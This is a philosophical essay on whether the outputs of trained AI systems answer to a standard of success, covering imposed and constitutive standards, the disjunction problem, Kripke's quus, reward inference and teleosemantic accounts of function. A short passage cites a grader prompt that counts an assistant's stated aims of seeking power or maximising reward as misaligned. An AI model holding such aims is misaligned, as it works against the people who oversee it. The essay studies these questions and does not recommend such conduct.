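# Whether the outputs of trained AI systems answer to a standard of success

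## What a standard of success is, and how AI systems are trained

A standard of success determines whether an output is correct or whether it achieves a goal. People apply such standards to artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they say that an image classifier got a photograph wrong, a chess program blundered, or a chatbot invented a court case. Philosophers have long asked where these standards come from, and whether some things have them independently of anyone's judgment. Trained AI systems are a new and difficult case because engineers set up a learning process that produces the system, and nobody specifies what each part of it should do.

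The philosopher Butlin (2022) gives three examples in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but there is nothing it is supposed to do, so nothing it does can be a mistake. A heart has a function, which is what a part or system is supposed to do rather than what it merely happens to do. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but a heart is failing only if it pumps badly. An agent pursues goals, and one can judge its actions by whether they help it reach those goals. A heart is subject to a standard of success without being an agent, so having a function and having goals are different ways of being subject to one.

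A trained network may belong with the heart, the agent or the glacier. If it belongs with the glacier, the only standards for judging it are the ones people apply to it. A hydrologist can grade glaciers accurately and usefully by how much drinking water they supply, but a glacier that supplies little has not gone wrong. A sceptic would say the same of a network with a low test score.

"Success" also covers two things that are easily confused. A label or a sentence is correct when it matches how things are. "Panda" is the right label for a picture of a panda, whatever happens next. An action succeeds when it achieves a goal, which does depend on what happens next. A salesman can make a sale by saying something false, and a doctor can tell a patient the truth and still fail to get him to stop smoking. In a video game, as Butlin notes, an action may leave the score unchanged and still be necessary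 for reaching the highest scores, so nobody can grade it without looking at the rest of the game.

### Constitutive and imposed standards

Some standards apply to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Philosophers call these standards constitutive, and their usual example is chess. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) argues that someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try for checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. He defines an activity A as constitutively aiming at a goal G if every instance of A aims at G, and aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A. If we also accept that whoever aims at G succeeds or fails by G, then G is a standard of success for A, and a chess player has reason to make a rook move that brings mate nearer.

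Someone who plays chess to lose, against a child for instance, seems not to aim at checkmate. Katsafanas replies that such a player is doing something more complicated, in which a further aim overrides the aim of checkmate. "He is playing chess" is then true but leaves out what matters, much as "she is talking" does for someone in a job interview. The reply seems right, but it shows that the example depends heavily on the player's aims. A program that prints legal moves plays chess in this strict sense only if it aims at checkmate, and whether a program aims at anything is disputed, so calling what it does "chess" doesn't give it a standard of success.

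The other stock example, from Christine Korsgaard, is a house. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, describes it to criticise what she bases on it. A house is something whose parts fit together so that it can serve as a habitable shelter. A house that lets in the rain is therefore defective as a house. If the owner paints it fluorescent purple, the neighbours may also call it a bad house, but that standard comes from their taste, not from what a house is. Lavin (2017), in *Forms of Rational Agency*, makes the same distinction between a dog show, where judges impose breed standards arbitrarily, and a veterinarian's office, where the standards of health apply to the dog because of what it is.

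A standard is imposed when an outside evaluator applies it and could exchange it for another without changing the system. The show judges, for example, could reward shorter ears next year without changing any of the dogs. AI researchers routinely change standards in this way. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), a study of how much energy AI agents use for each goal they complete successfully, scored the outputs after the experiment was over, then rescored the same outputs with two looser checks. One accepted outputs that listed several lettered options, which added 36 successes, and the other accepted any appearance of the expected number, which added 146.

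Even in mathematics, the fact that a question has a right answer does not mean that a given device is supposed to produce it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rightly separates domains such as arithmetic, whose own structure fixes the right answer, from aesthetic judgment and creative work, where correctness depends on a population of evaluators. Arithmetic makes 56 the right answer to 7 × 8, but a random number generator that prints 54 after someone types "7 × 8" has made no mistake, because it is not supposed to output the product.

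### Three tests

Possible sources of a standard for a trained system include its behaviour, its training history, the intentions of its designers and users, reward, the norms of language, and the system's own grasp of reasons. Whatever its source, the standard must allow for error, be determinate enough to settle which outputs are errors, and belong to the system and not only to its evaluator.

Constitutive standards have trouble allowing for error. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, uses the name Violability for the requirement that a norm can apply to a thing without the thing satisfying it. She quotes an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. A chemist who finds that the metal in the sample tray has atomic number 82 has not discovered defective gold, because the metal isn't gold. Silverstein makes the same point against Korsgaard. If the capacity to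 chop is what makes something an axe, a thing that cannot chop is not an axe, so it can't be a bad axe.

Korsgaard answers that membership in a kind comes in degrees, so a house that shelters people poorly is still a house to some extent. Silverstein objects that a false belief is fully a belief and yet altogether wrong, which would be impossible if every failing made a thing less of its kind. A chatbot's false sentence is likewise fully a sentence and wrong. One way to avoid the problem is to say that a house is *for* sheltering people, whether or not it does, because of something outside its present organisation, such as the builder's intentions. Silverstein adds that judging a thing by its purpose in this way gives nobody a reason to act. Calling a cotton knife bad means only that it doesn't do what knives are for. That thin sense of "bad" is enough for asking whether an output is an error.

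The error test rules out "compute what the weights and input determine" as a network's standard, because a network always does this, hardware faults aside. Where nobody can break a rule, there is plausibly no norm at work. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online conversation between Ramana, Steve and John, gives a parallel case in the old Windows solitaire game, which snapped an illegally placed card back to where it had been. Steve half remembers the example from a lecture by Railton.

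A separate requirement, determinacy, is that the facts settle which standard applies. Suppose that some photographs of wolves in a training set are labelled "husky", and that the trained classifier then calls a new wolf a husky. The output is an error if the classifier's standard is to name the animal, but correct if its standard is to label pictures as the labellers did. Saying that the classifier is supposed to classify images doesn't settle which standard it has. Some vagueness is harmless, since nobody can say exactly how weak a heartbeat must get before the heart is failing. But the requirement isn't met when two standards fit the facts equally well and give opposite verdicts on a plain case.

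Ownership is the hardest of the three to pin down. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, call for distinguishing a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it. The two are easily confused in the case of robots. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde observe in *Defining Agency* that people often call a robot an agent because it works according to performance criteria that an observer or designer finds useful. Showing that a standard is constitutive of a thing does not establish ownership either. According to Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, the function of a hammer is to enable a person to pound in nails. It has to be heavy enough for the nail and light enough for the arm, and it does not work at all for a fish. The hammer's standard therefore comes with the kind of thing it is, but exists because of creatures with hands.

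Whether the hammer's standard belongs to it depends on how strictly one takes "belong". On a mild reading, the standard only has to stay with the thing no matter who grades it. This excludes the dog show and probably includes the hammer, although Ramana and colleagues raise the case of a hammer that someone now uses only as a doorstop. Steve reports that most philosophers see no deep fact about that hammer's function beyond people's intentions. On a strict reading, which takes living things as its model, the standard has to arise from the system itself, for instance because the system benefits when it succeeds. This excludes the hammer.

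Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria arise from the system or are imposed by someone else. A schoolchild who marks her own homework from the answers at the back of the book evaluates her own work, but uses criteria from outside. Rafiee and Sutton hold that image classifiers and large language models lack both self-evaluation and criteria of their own. They compare these systems to an organism that must keep itself going and can fail to do so. This is a demanding test, and other theories of where standards come from do not share it.

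### What feedback each kind of training gives

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights, and training methods differ in what information determines the changes.

In supervised learning, the training program has the right answer for each example. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The training program takes an image from the training set, and the network assigns a probability to each category. The program compares those probabilities with the image's label, works out how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that label more likely. It repeats this for the rest of the set. In textbook terms, an unknown function *f* maps each image to its correct label, and training looks for a function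 *h* that approximates *f*. The network's output for one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

Pre-training, the first stage in building a language model, works in much the same way but without the human labellers. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to possible next pieces. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The target is whatever the writer wrote, so if a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right answer for the purposes of the weight update. Here too, the model's predictions don't affect what it receives next during training, but they do in use, when the software adds each output to the input and runs the model again to produce a longer text.

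Reinforcement learning does without right answers. At each step the system receives the state of its environment and produces an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that the system has learned, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as reward. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error term:

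R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Suppose that in a game, picking up a key earns nothing, and opening a door with it earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update changes an estimate by half the error. The first time the door opens, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time the system picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. Credit has passed back from opening the door to picking up the key, although the feedback never indicated that picking up the key was right.

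Fine-tuning is further training that turns a pre-trained language model into something like an assistant. Fine-tuning on selected examples of good answers is supervised learning again, while fine-tuning on human preferences adds a reward. To make InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same prompt, trained a second network (a reward model) to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. These scores stand in for human judges, and training on them changes the weights set in pre-training. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* describes the evaluator in such a set-up as playing the role that the structure of the domain plays for arithmetic. For code or mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a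 program passes its tests.

Engineers often freeze a model's weights after training. A user's complaint then changes nothing in the model unless the developer uses it in another round of training, so a standard that comes from training would have to apply to later outputs that get no feedback. Engineers' terms such as "correct label" and "reward" are not evidence for or against a standard of success, because they are approving names for a physical process in which the system receives a number and its weights change.

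### Hallucinations, bugs and misaligned goals

In everyday talk about AI failures, people assume a standard of success. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis. Calling it a hallucination implies that it is an error, even though the same words may be a very good prediction of what people tend to write. A bug is a departure from what somebody meant the software to do. A goal is misaligned only relative to some set of goals that would have been acceptable.

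The choice of standard also affects what one expects to find when a model makes an error. If the model has a standard of its own and that standard is truth, a false answer is a malfunction, and it makes sense to look inside the network for the part that failed. If the only standard is the user's, there may be no failed part, because the network did what training shaped it to do. The remedy is then to train the model differently or use it for something else.

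A standard of success can be written out explicitly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a grader to sort an assistant's stated goals by whether they are consistent with being helpful, harmless and honest. Curiosity and enjoyment of the work count as benign, while seeking power and maximising reward or score count as misaligned. Reinforcement learning, however, adjusts a system to increase its reward, so a system that got a high score in training would still be graded as misaligned if it said it wanted one.

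## Why behaviour alone does not fix a standard

Any record of a system's behaviour fits several standards of success, and these differ in which outputs count as errors. Behaviour is still the most obvious place to look for a standard. A chess program that keeps reaching checkmate seems to aim at checkmate, and a classifier that answers "panda" to nearly every panda seems meant to name animals.

### Horses, and cows at night

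Suppose a network has an internal state that becomes active when a picture shows a horse, and also when it shows a cow at night. We would naturally say that the network mistakes the cows for horses. This assumes that the state has a content, meaning that it represents something as being the case, and that its content is "horse". On this assumption, the state misrepresents the picture when a cow activates it, because its content doesn't match what the picture shows.

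But what makes "horse" the content? In another online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve and John recount that philosophers began with a correlational view, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about. The state in the example carries information about horses, but it carries more about the class "horse, or cow at night", because it is active for exactly the members of that class. If that is its content, the network was right about the cows too. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the rival content.

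Any state can be interpreted so that it never errs, by taking its content to be "one of the inputs that activate this state". More data doesn't help, because any new input that activates the state also fits that content. Steve applies the point to a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. He says people can call this a misclassification because they bring a standard on which only real cats should count.

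John applies this problem to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network represent. Researchers mostly look for activity that correlates with some feature of the input. If a state represents horses but sometimes activates for cows by mistake, it will look to them as if it has several meanings. They can't tell from correlations alone whether they have found a horse detector that makes mistakes or an accurate horse-or-cow detector.

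One reader of the dialogue replied that the error lies in the predictions that follow. Someone who takes the shape outside for a horse expects to see a horse when the flashlight goes on. If a cow appears, the expectation was wrong, whereas someone who expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability really did have the disjunctive concept. The reply is good because it considers what a state leads to as well as what causes it, but it doesn't help with a classifier that outputs a label and stops. When there is a further prediction, somebody still has to say what it predicts. The state we describe as "expecting brown fur" also occurs in various circumstances, so it can be read disjunctively too. Steve and John try to solve this problem by appealing to functions. On their account, a state can be *for* detecting horses even while it responds to a cow.

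### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a more general version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", the right answer is 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the rule that he claims she was following, which Kripke named quus:

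x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus is a function that matches plus on every sum a person has done so far but gives 5 for 68 and 57, so her past answers fit both functions equally well. Kripke's sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125, and that she remembers her past calculations perfectly. He asks for a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, and that also explains why she ought to answer 125 now.

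A natural answer is that she was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. She has done only finitely many sums, but a disposition also covers cases that never came up. Paul Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* treats Kripke's rejection of this answer as the important and controversial step, since it is a familiar point that actual use alone doesn't settle meaning.

Kripke objects that a speaker's dispositions are finite, as her past answers are. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Appealing to what she would say with unlimited time and memory does not help, because it assumes that she would still follow the same rule, and which rule she follows is what is in dispute. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If her dispositions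 settle what she means, she does not mean addition, and 115 is correct. Finally, meaning addition by "plus" is supposed to settle what a speaker should say, whereas a disposition concerns what she will say.

None of this depends on her being human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's arguments use no facts about whatever has the content, so they apply to anything that is said to have it. A trained network is an especially clear case because its weights determine its output, and so its dispositions, for every input it can take. But the only standard these dispositions supply is "compute what the weights determine", which fails the error test.

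Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They point out that a probability distribution over next words, like a disposition, contains nothing that justifies one way of extending it beyond the cases that formed it. They also found that models trained on addition were almost perfectly accurate for numbers of the lengths that occurred in training, but that accuracy collapsed for longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none eliminated the sharp drop in accuracy beyond it.

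Barman and colleagues take the models' sudden failure on long numbers as a sign that they never learned the rule for addition, since a system that follows a rule should get worse gradually as it runs short of memory or precision. This seems to be good evidence about what the models can do, but it doesn't settle what they are supposed to do. A model that fails on long numbers could be adding badly, or it could be perfectly computing a quus-like function that matches addition only on shorter numbers. We can separate its memory lapses from its departures from the rule only after deciding which rule it has. The same question would arise for a model that showed no sudden failure, because there would always be longer numbers it hadn't been tested on.

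The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives no reason to think that only people have standards. Nearly everyone believes that people do mean addition by "plus". Either the sceptic demands too much, or something besides a person's own record of answers determines what that person means. Kripke proposes that the community's practice of checking one another's answers determines it.

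### What a cleaning robot wants

Quus looks contrived, so one might choose the simplest rule that fits instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined this approach for preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any system that acts.

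Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the system wants. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, and represents how well the system acts on what it wants. Biases, blind spots and incompetence belong to the planner. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing.

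Suppose that a cleaning robot reaches a junction with dirt on the right, and turns left. It does this every time. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Reward function | Planner | Was the left turn a success? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for turning towards dirt, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the lowest reward | No, it failed |
| 1 for turning left, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the highest reward | Yes |
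| 0 for everything | Turns left whatever the reward function is | Neither |

The same turn is a failure if the robot wants dirt, a success if it wants left turns, and neither if it wants nothing. A robot with its steering wired backwards would behave like the seemingly perverse planner in the first row, and an engineer would report that as a fault. Moving the dirt doesn't settle the question either. If the robot turns right when the dirt is on the left, it no longer seems to want left turns, but its behaviour still fits a reward function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation.

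This replacement is available for every policy, and it yields one of three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. In each of them, one part does all the work:

- An indifferent planner outputs *π* whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever *π* does and 0 to everything else.
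- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one just described.

A fourth trick starts from a sensible pair of planner *p* and reward function *R*. The planner −*p* treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. If a man's behaviour fits the hypothesis that he wants to be healthy and is fairly competent, it therefore fits equally well the hypothesis that he wants to be ill and is hopeless at it. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy.

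Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though "hopeless at being ill" sounds like a needlessly elaborate theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair generates the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. One can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so these pairs are all close to that minimum length. The negated pair is only two minus signs longer than the original.

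The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those few extra operations are short. Someone could invent a language that abbreviates the true pair to a single symbol. It is only a conjecture that the pair most people would regard as the true one for a human being is *more* complex than the degenerate pairs. The argument for it is that such a pair would have to record a great deal about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. The conjecture may be false for a simple robot, since its planner and reward function could both be short. The true and degenerate pairs would then be about equally simple, so simplicity still wouldn't decide whether the robot failed.

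An observer can do much better by assuming that the system acts optimally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that, under this and some other strong assumptions, an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify the goal. But an optimal agent never chooses wrongly, so a standard found this way can't be used to pick out the system's mistakes, which was most of its purpose. An observer who assumes anything weaker than optimality needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational or as a likely thing to want. People plainly share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but they can't have got them from behaviour alone.

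Reading the robot's code would rule out some standards, but perhaps fewer than one might expect. Suppose the code stores a number for each outcome and picks the action whose outcome has the lowest number. An engineer would call the numbers penalties and the robot sensible, but the same code also fits a description on which the numbers are rewards and the robot is perverse.

### The intentional stance

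The best-known reply is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, having beliefs and goals is just being reliably predictable in this way. The stance makes a normative assumption, that the agent is rational, which excludes the perverse planners from the start. It also allows for error, since a chess program that blunders once in fifty moves is still easiest to predict as something that is trying to win. But attributing wants to a robot that always turns left adds nothing to the prediction that it will turn left.

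*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. Given a candidate goal, the measure uses a family of model agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. It finds the model that best predicts the system's actual choices and scores how much better that model predicts them than random guessing does.

Their example is a mouse that can step left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that step a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual step is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

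This measure gives a precise sense in which one goal explains behaviour better than another, but it has several of the earlier difficulties, as MacDermott and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A goal and its opposite get the same score, because the family of agents it considers includes some that do worse than chance. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it and 0.69 for wanting to avoid it. Making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random fixes this, but only by assuming that things don't consistently defeat their own purposes. If the list of candidate goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy also gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The measure avoids this only if the researcher leaves the system's own actions out of the goal and measures goals about, say, where the mouse ends up.

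In one experiment, agents in a grid world with a cliff along one side followed the best policy for a reward function that rewarded reaching a goal region. Possible goals were scored by how much evidence the agents' behaviour gave of pursuing them. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward function fell, because reaching the region became easier and so gave less evidence of any aim. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The best policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that covered only those squares predicted the agents' behaviour better than the true reward function did. If a gust of wind carried such an agent to one of the farther squares, it would succeed by the reward function it was built to maximise but fail by the goal that best predicts its behaviour.

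Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse may take the same path whether it wants cheese, this piece of cheese or to stave off hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This goes a little too far. The facts about the mouse don't supply the list of candidate goals, but once somebody has chosen the list, it is a matter of fact which goal best predicts what the mouse does. We can test the candidates by, for example, swapping the cheese for bread.

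### Language models that stack blocks

Prediction scores run together two ways of doing badly. A mouse that wants the cheese but has no sense of smell wanders at random, and so scores the same as a mouse that wants nothing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate lack of ability from lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

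(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance given the model's abilities − random performance)

If random towers averaged 15 cm and a model could reach 19 cm by using its skills fully, building 18 cm towers would earn it a score of three quarters. A model with poor skills can still get a full score by using them fully.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, with a noisy measuring tool it could use as often as it liked. The experimenters also tested the model on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances. The experimenters ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and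 April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

Most models fell short of full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models themselves.

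It's less clear that the formula detects a standard, because it needs a performance measure, and the experimenters chose tower height. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal given in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to be brief and to finish promptly. By the standard "give a decent answer quickly", a model that took only one round of measurements may have succeeded. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities to meet a standard that somebody else supplied.

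A system that keeps a goal under pressure might more plausibly be said to have that goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, describes a scale of such persistence, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical texts. At the lowest level, a system only reacts. At the next, it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and at the level above that, it keeps the goal for the length of one context. But persistence can't be enough, because the robot that always turns left would then rate highly.

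Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grid worlds to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Those moves are mistakes if the model's only goal is the one in the prompt, but not if it has also acquired a goal of collecting keys, and the record of moves fits both descriptions.

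Researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read information off a network's internal activity, on a model that moves an agent through a grid. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. This improves on watching behaviour alone, because a move that makes no sense on the actual grid may make sense on the grid the model represents, which suggests a false belief rather than a strange goal. But the probes learn from correlations between activity and facts about the grid, so the disjunction problem returns. When a probe places the goal one square too far left, the model may have misrepresented the goal's position, or the activity may stand for something slightly different.

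### Prediction and failure

So predictive gain depends on a list of candidate goals and an assumption about rationality. One could accept both and still doubt that the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour is a standard of success for it. The hypothesis that water on a hillside has the goal of getting as low as possible predicts its path far better than chance, but water that collects in a hollow halfway down has not failed at anything.

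A defender of the intentional stance can answer that talk of goals adds nothing here, because we can predict the water's behaviour at least as well from physics. But the same is true of a neural network. Anyone who can run its weights on an input can predict its output without mentioning goals. The intentional stance helps because human beings can't do that arithmetic in their heads. Whether a network has a goal would then depend on how good the observer is at arithmetic, and a standard that depends on the observer doesn't belong to the network, even on the mild reading of "belong".

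A standard can also apply to something that fails to meet it. A stopped heart does not do what the hypothesis "it pumps blood" predicts, yet it is still supposed to pump. If so, something other than its present behaviour must explain why, and the history that produced hearts is an obvious candidate.

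## How training could give a network's parts functions

On the selected-effects theory, which Butlin calls a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump because pumping explains why hearts exist today. Pumping helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts. Thumping did not help them, so it is not the heart's function. Because of this history, even a stopped heart is still supposed to pump. Philosophers call functions that depend on a causal history etiological. If training resembles natural selection closely enough, the parts of a network may have functions too, and they could then malfunction regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

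### Hearts, live poles and gas leaks

Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his definition. The function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Neither condition is quite right. A stopped heart pumps nothing, so by the first condition pumping isn't its function, and malfunction becomes impossible. The second condition counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but that isn't its function. In a similar case from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

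Later philosophers dropped the first condition and tightened the second by requiring a process of selection. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. The function comes from the history of the type, so even a defective part has it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so the account easily passes the error test. A function may even go unfulfilled nearly all the time. Most sperm, for example, die without fertilising anything.

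A part can also lose its function. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

The main rival, the systemic theory, defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some complex activity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. The theory is easy to apply to a network, but somebody has to choose the activity, and a part that has stopped contributing has no obvious function that it is failing to perform. Some defenders of the theory treat malfunction as statistically unusual behaviour, and others think biology doesn't need the concept, but neither answer gives a trained network a standard of its own.

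### From functions to truth

A heart can fail to perform its function without being false. Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain content, and *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) sets out the basic account. Suppose a mechanism responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the mechanism's function is to achieve an end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. R is true if C holds and false if it doesn't.

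Vervet monkeys in Kenya have a separate alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Here R is the call, B is looking up and E is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is about, so the call means that there is an eagle. Suppose that jumpy monkeys also give the call for fast clouds and low aeroplanes, so often that most calls are false alarms. The call then correlates better with "eagle, cloud or aeroplane" than with "eagle". But looking up at a cloud never helped a monkey survive, so the false alarms are errors however common they are. Selection could still favour jumpy callers, because a needless glance does much less harm than a missed eagle. This account improves on the correlational view, which could not exclude the disjunctive content.

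The recipe also separates truth from practical success. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool by chance halfway there. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief that there was water in the stream didn't perform its function.

Teleosemanticists disagree about whether a state's content depends on the mechanism that uses the state or the one that produces it. Ruth Millikan says it depends on the user, which she calls the consumer. She asks what match between the state and the world was needed on the past occasions when using the state helped keep such consumers in existence. Fred Dretske starts from the information the state carries. For him, a state indicates a condition if, given local circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. The state represents the condition if it has acquired the function of indicating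 that condition, for instance because an animal learned to use the state to control a movement. Critics doubt that states are ever that reliable, even during learning, whereas Millikan requires only that the match held often enough to be useful.

Etiological theorists disagree about which histories can give something a function. If only evolution could, no part of an artificial network would have an etiological function. Papineau and Dretske both allow learning, and Millikan allows the selection of ideas that people copy from one another. Nicholas Shea holds that natural selection and learning from feedback each give a feature the function of producing the effects that stabilised it. He picks out these two processes because both build complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly. A leaking hose is not such a system, so Shea can exclude it, but this is more a restriction to good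 cases than an explanation of why leaks lack functions. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, on the grounds that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already discussed neural networks that learn.

### Weights that lower the loss

In training, the loss *L* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. The simplest update rule is

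new weights = old weights − η ∇*L*

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇*L* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.

A simple panda detector might score a picture by two features, eye patches and bamboo. Its score is *w*₁ × (eye patches) + *w*₂ × (bamboo), and its loss is (score − target)², with a target of 1 for pandas and 0 for everything else. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first picture is a panda with clear eye patches (1) and some bamboo (0.5). The score is 0, so the loss is 1. The gradient is −2 for *w*₁ and −1 for *w*₂, so the update raises them to 0.2 and 0.1. The same picture would now score 0.25, with a loss of about 0.56. The second picture shows bamboo (1) without a panda. The detector gives it 0.1 when the target is 0, so *w*₂ falls to 0.08. *w*₁ doesn't change, because the eye-patch value is 0 and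 so its gradient is 0.

After training on many such pictures, *w*₁ is large because a large *w*₁ brings the scores nearer their targets. Multiplying by *w*₁ also warms the chip slightly, but this warmth is a side effect, like the heart's thumping, and doesn't explain the weight's value.

Butlin lists five elements of a process that generates norms, by which he means standards that are not arbitrary. The match with training an image classifier is fairly close:

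| Element | Natural selection | Training a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Something with features that the process preserves or modifies | A population and its traits | A network and its weights |
| An environment | The surroundings in which organisms live | The pictures, the labels and the program that compares outputs with labels |
| Inputs | The conditions facing a new generation | A picture |
| Outputs with effects on the environment | What the organisms do as a result of their traits | A probability for each label |
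| Feedback that determines which features last | How many offspring the organisms have | The loss, from which the program calculates the update |

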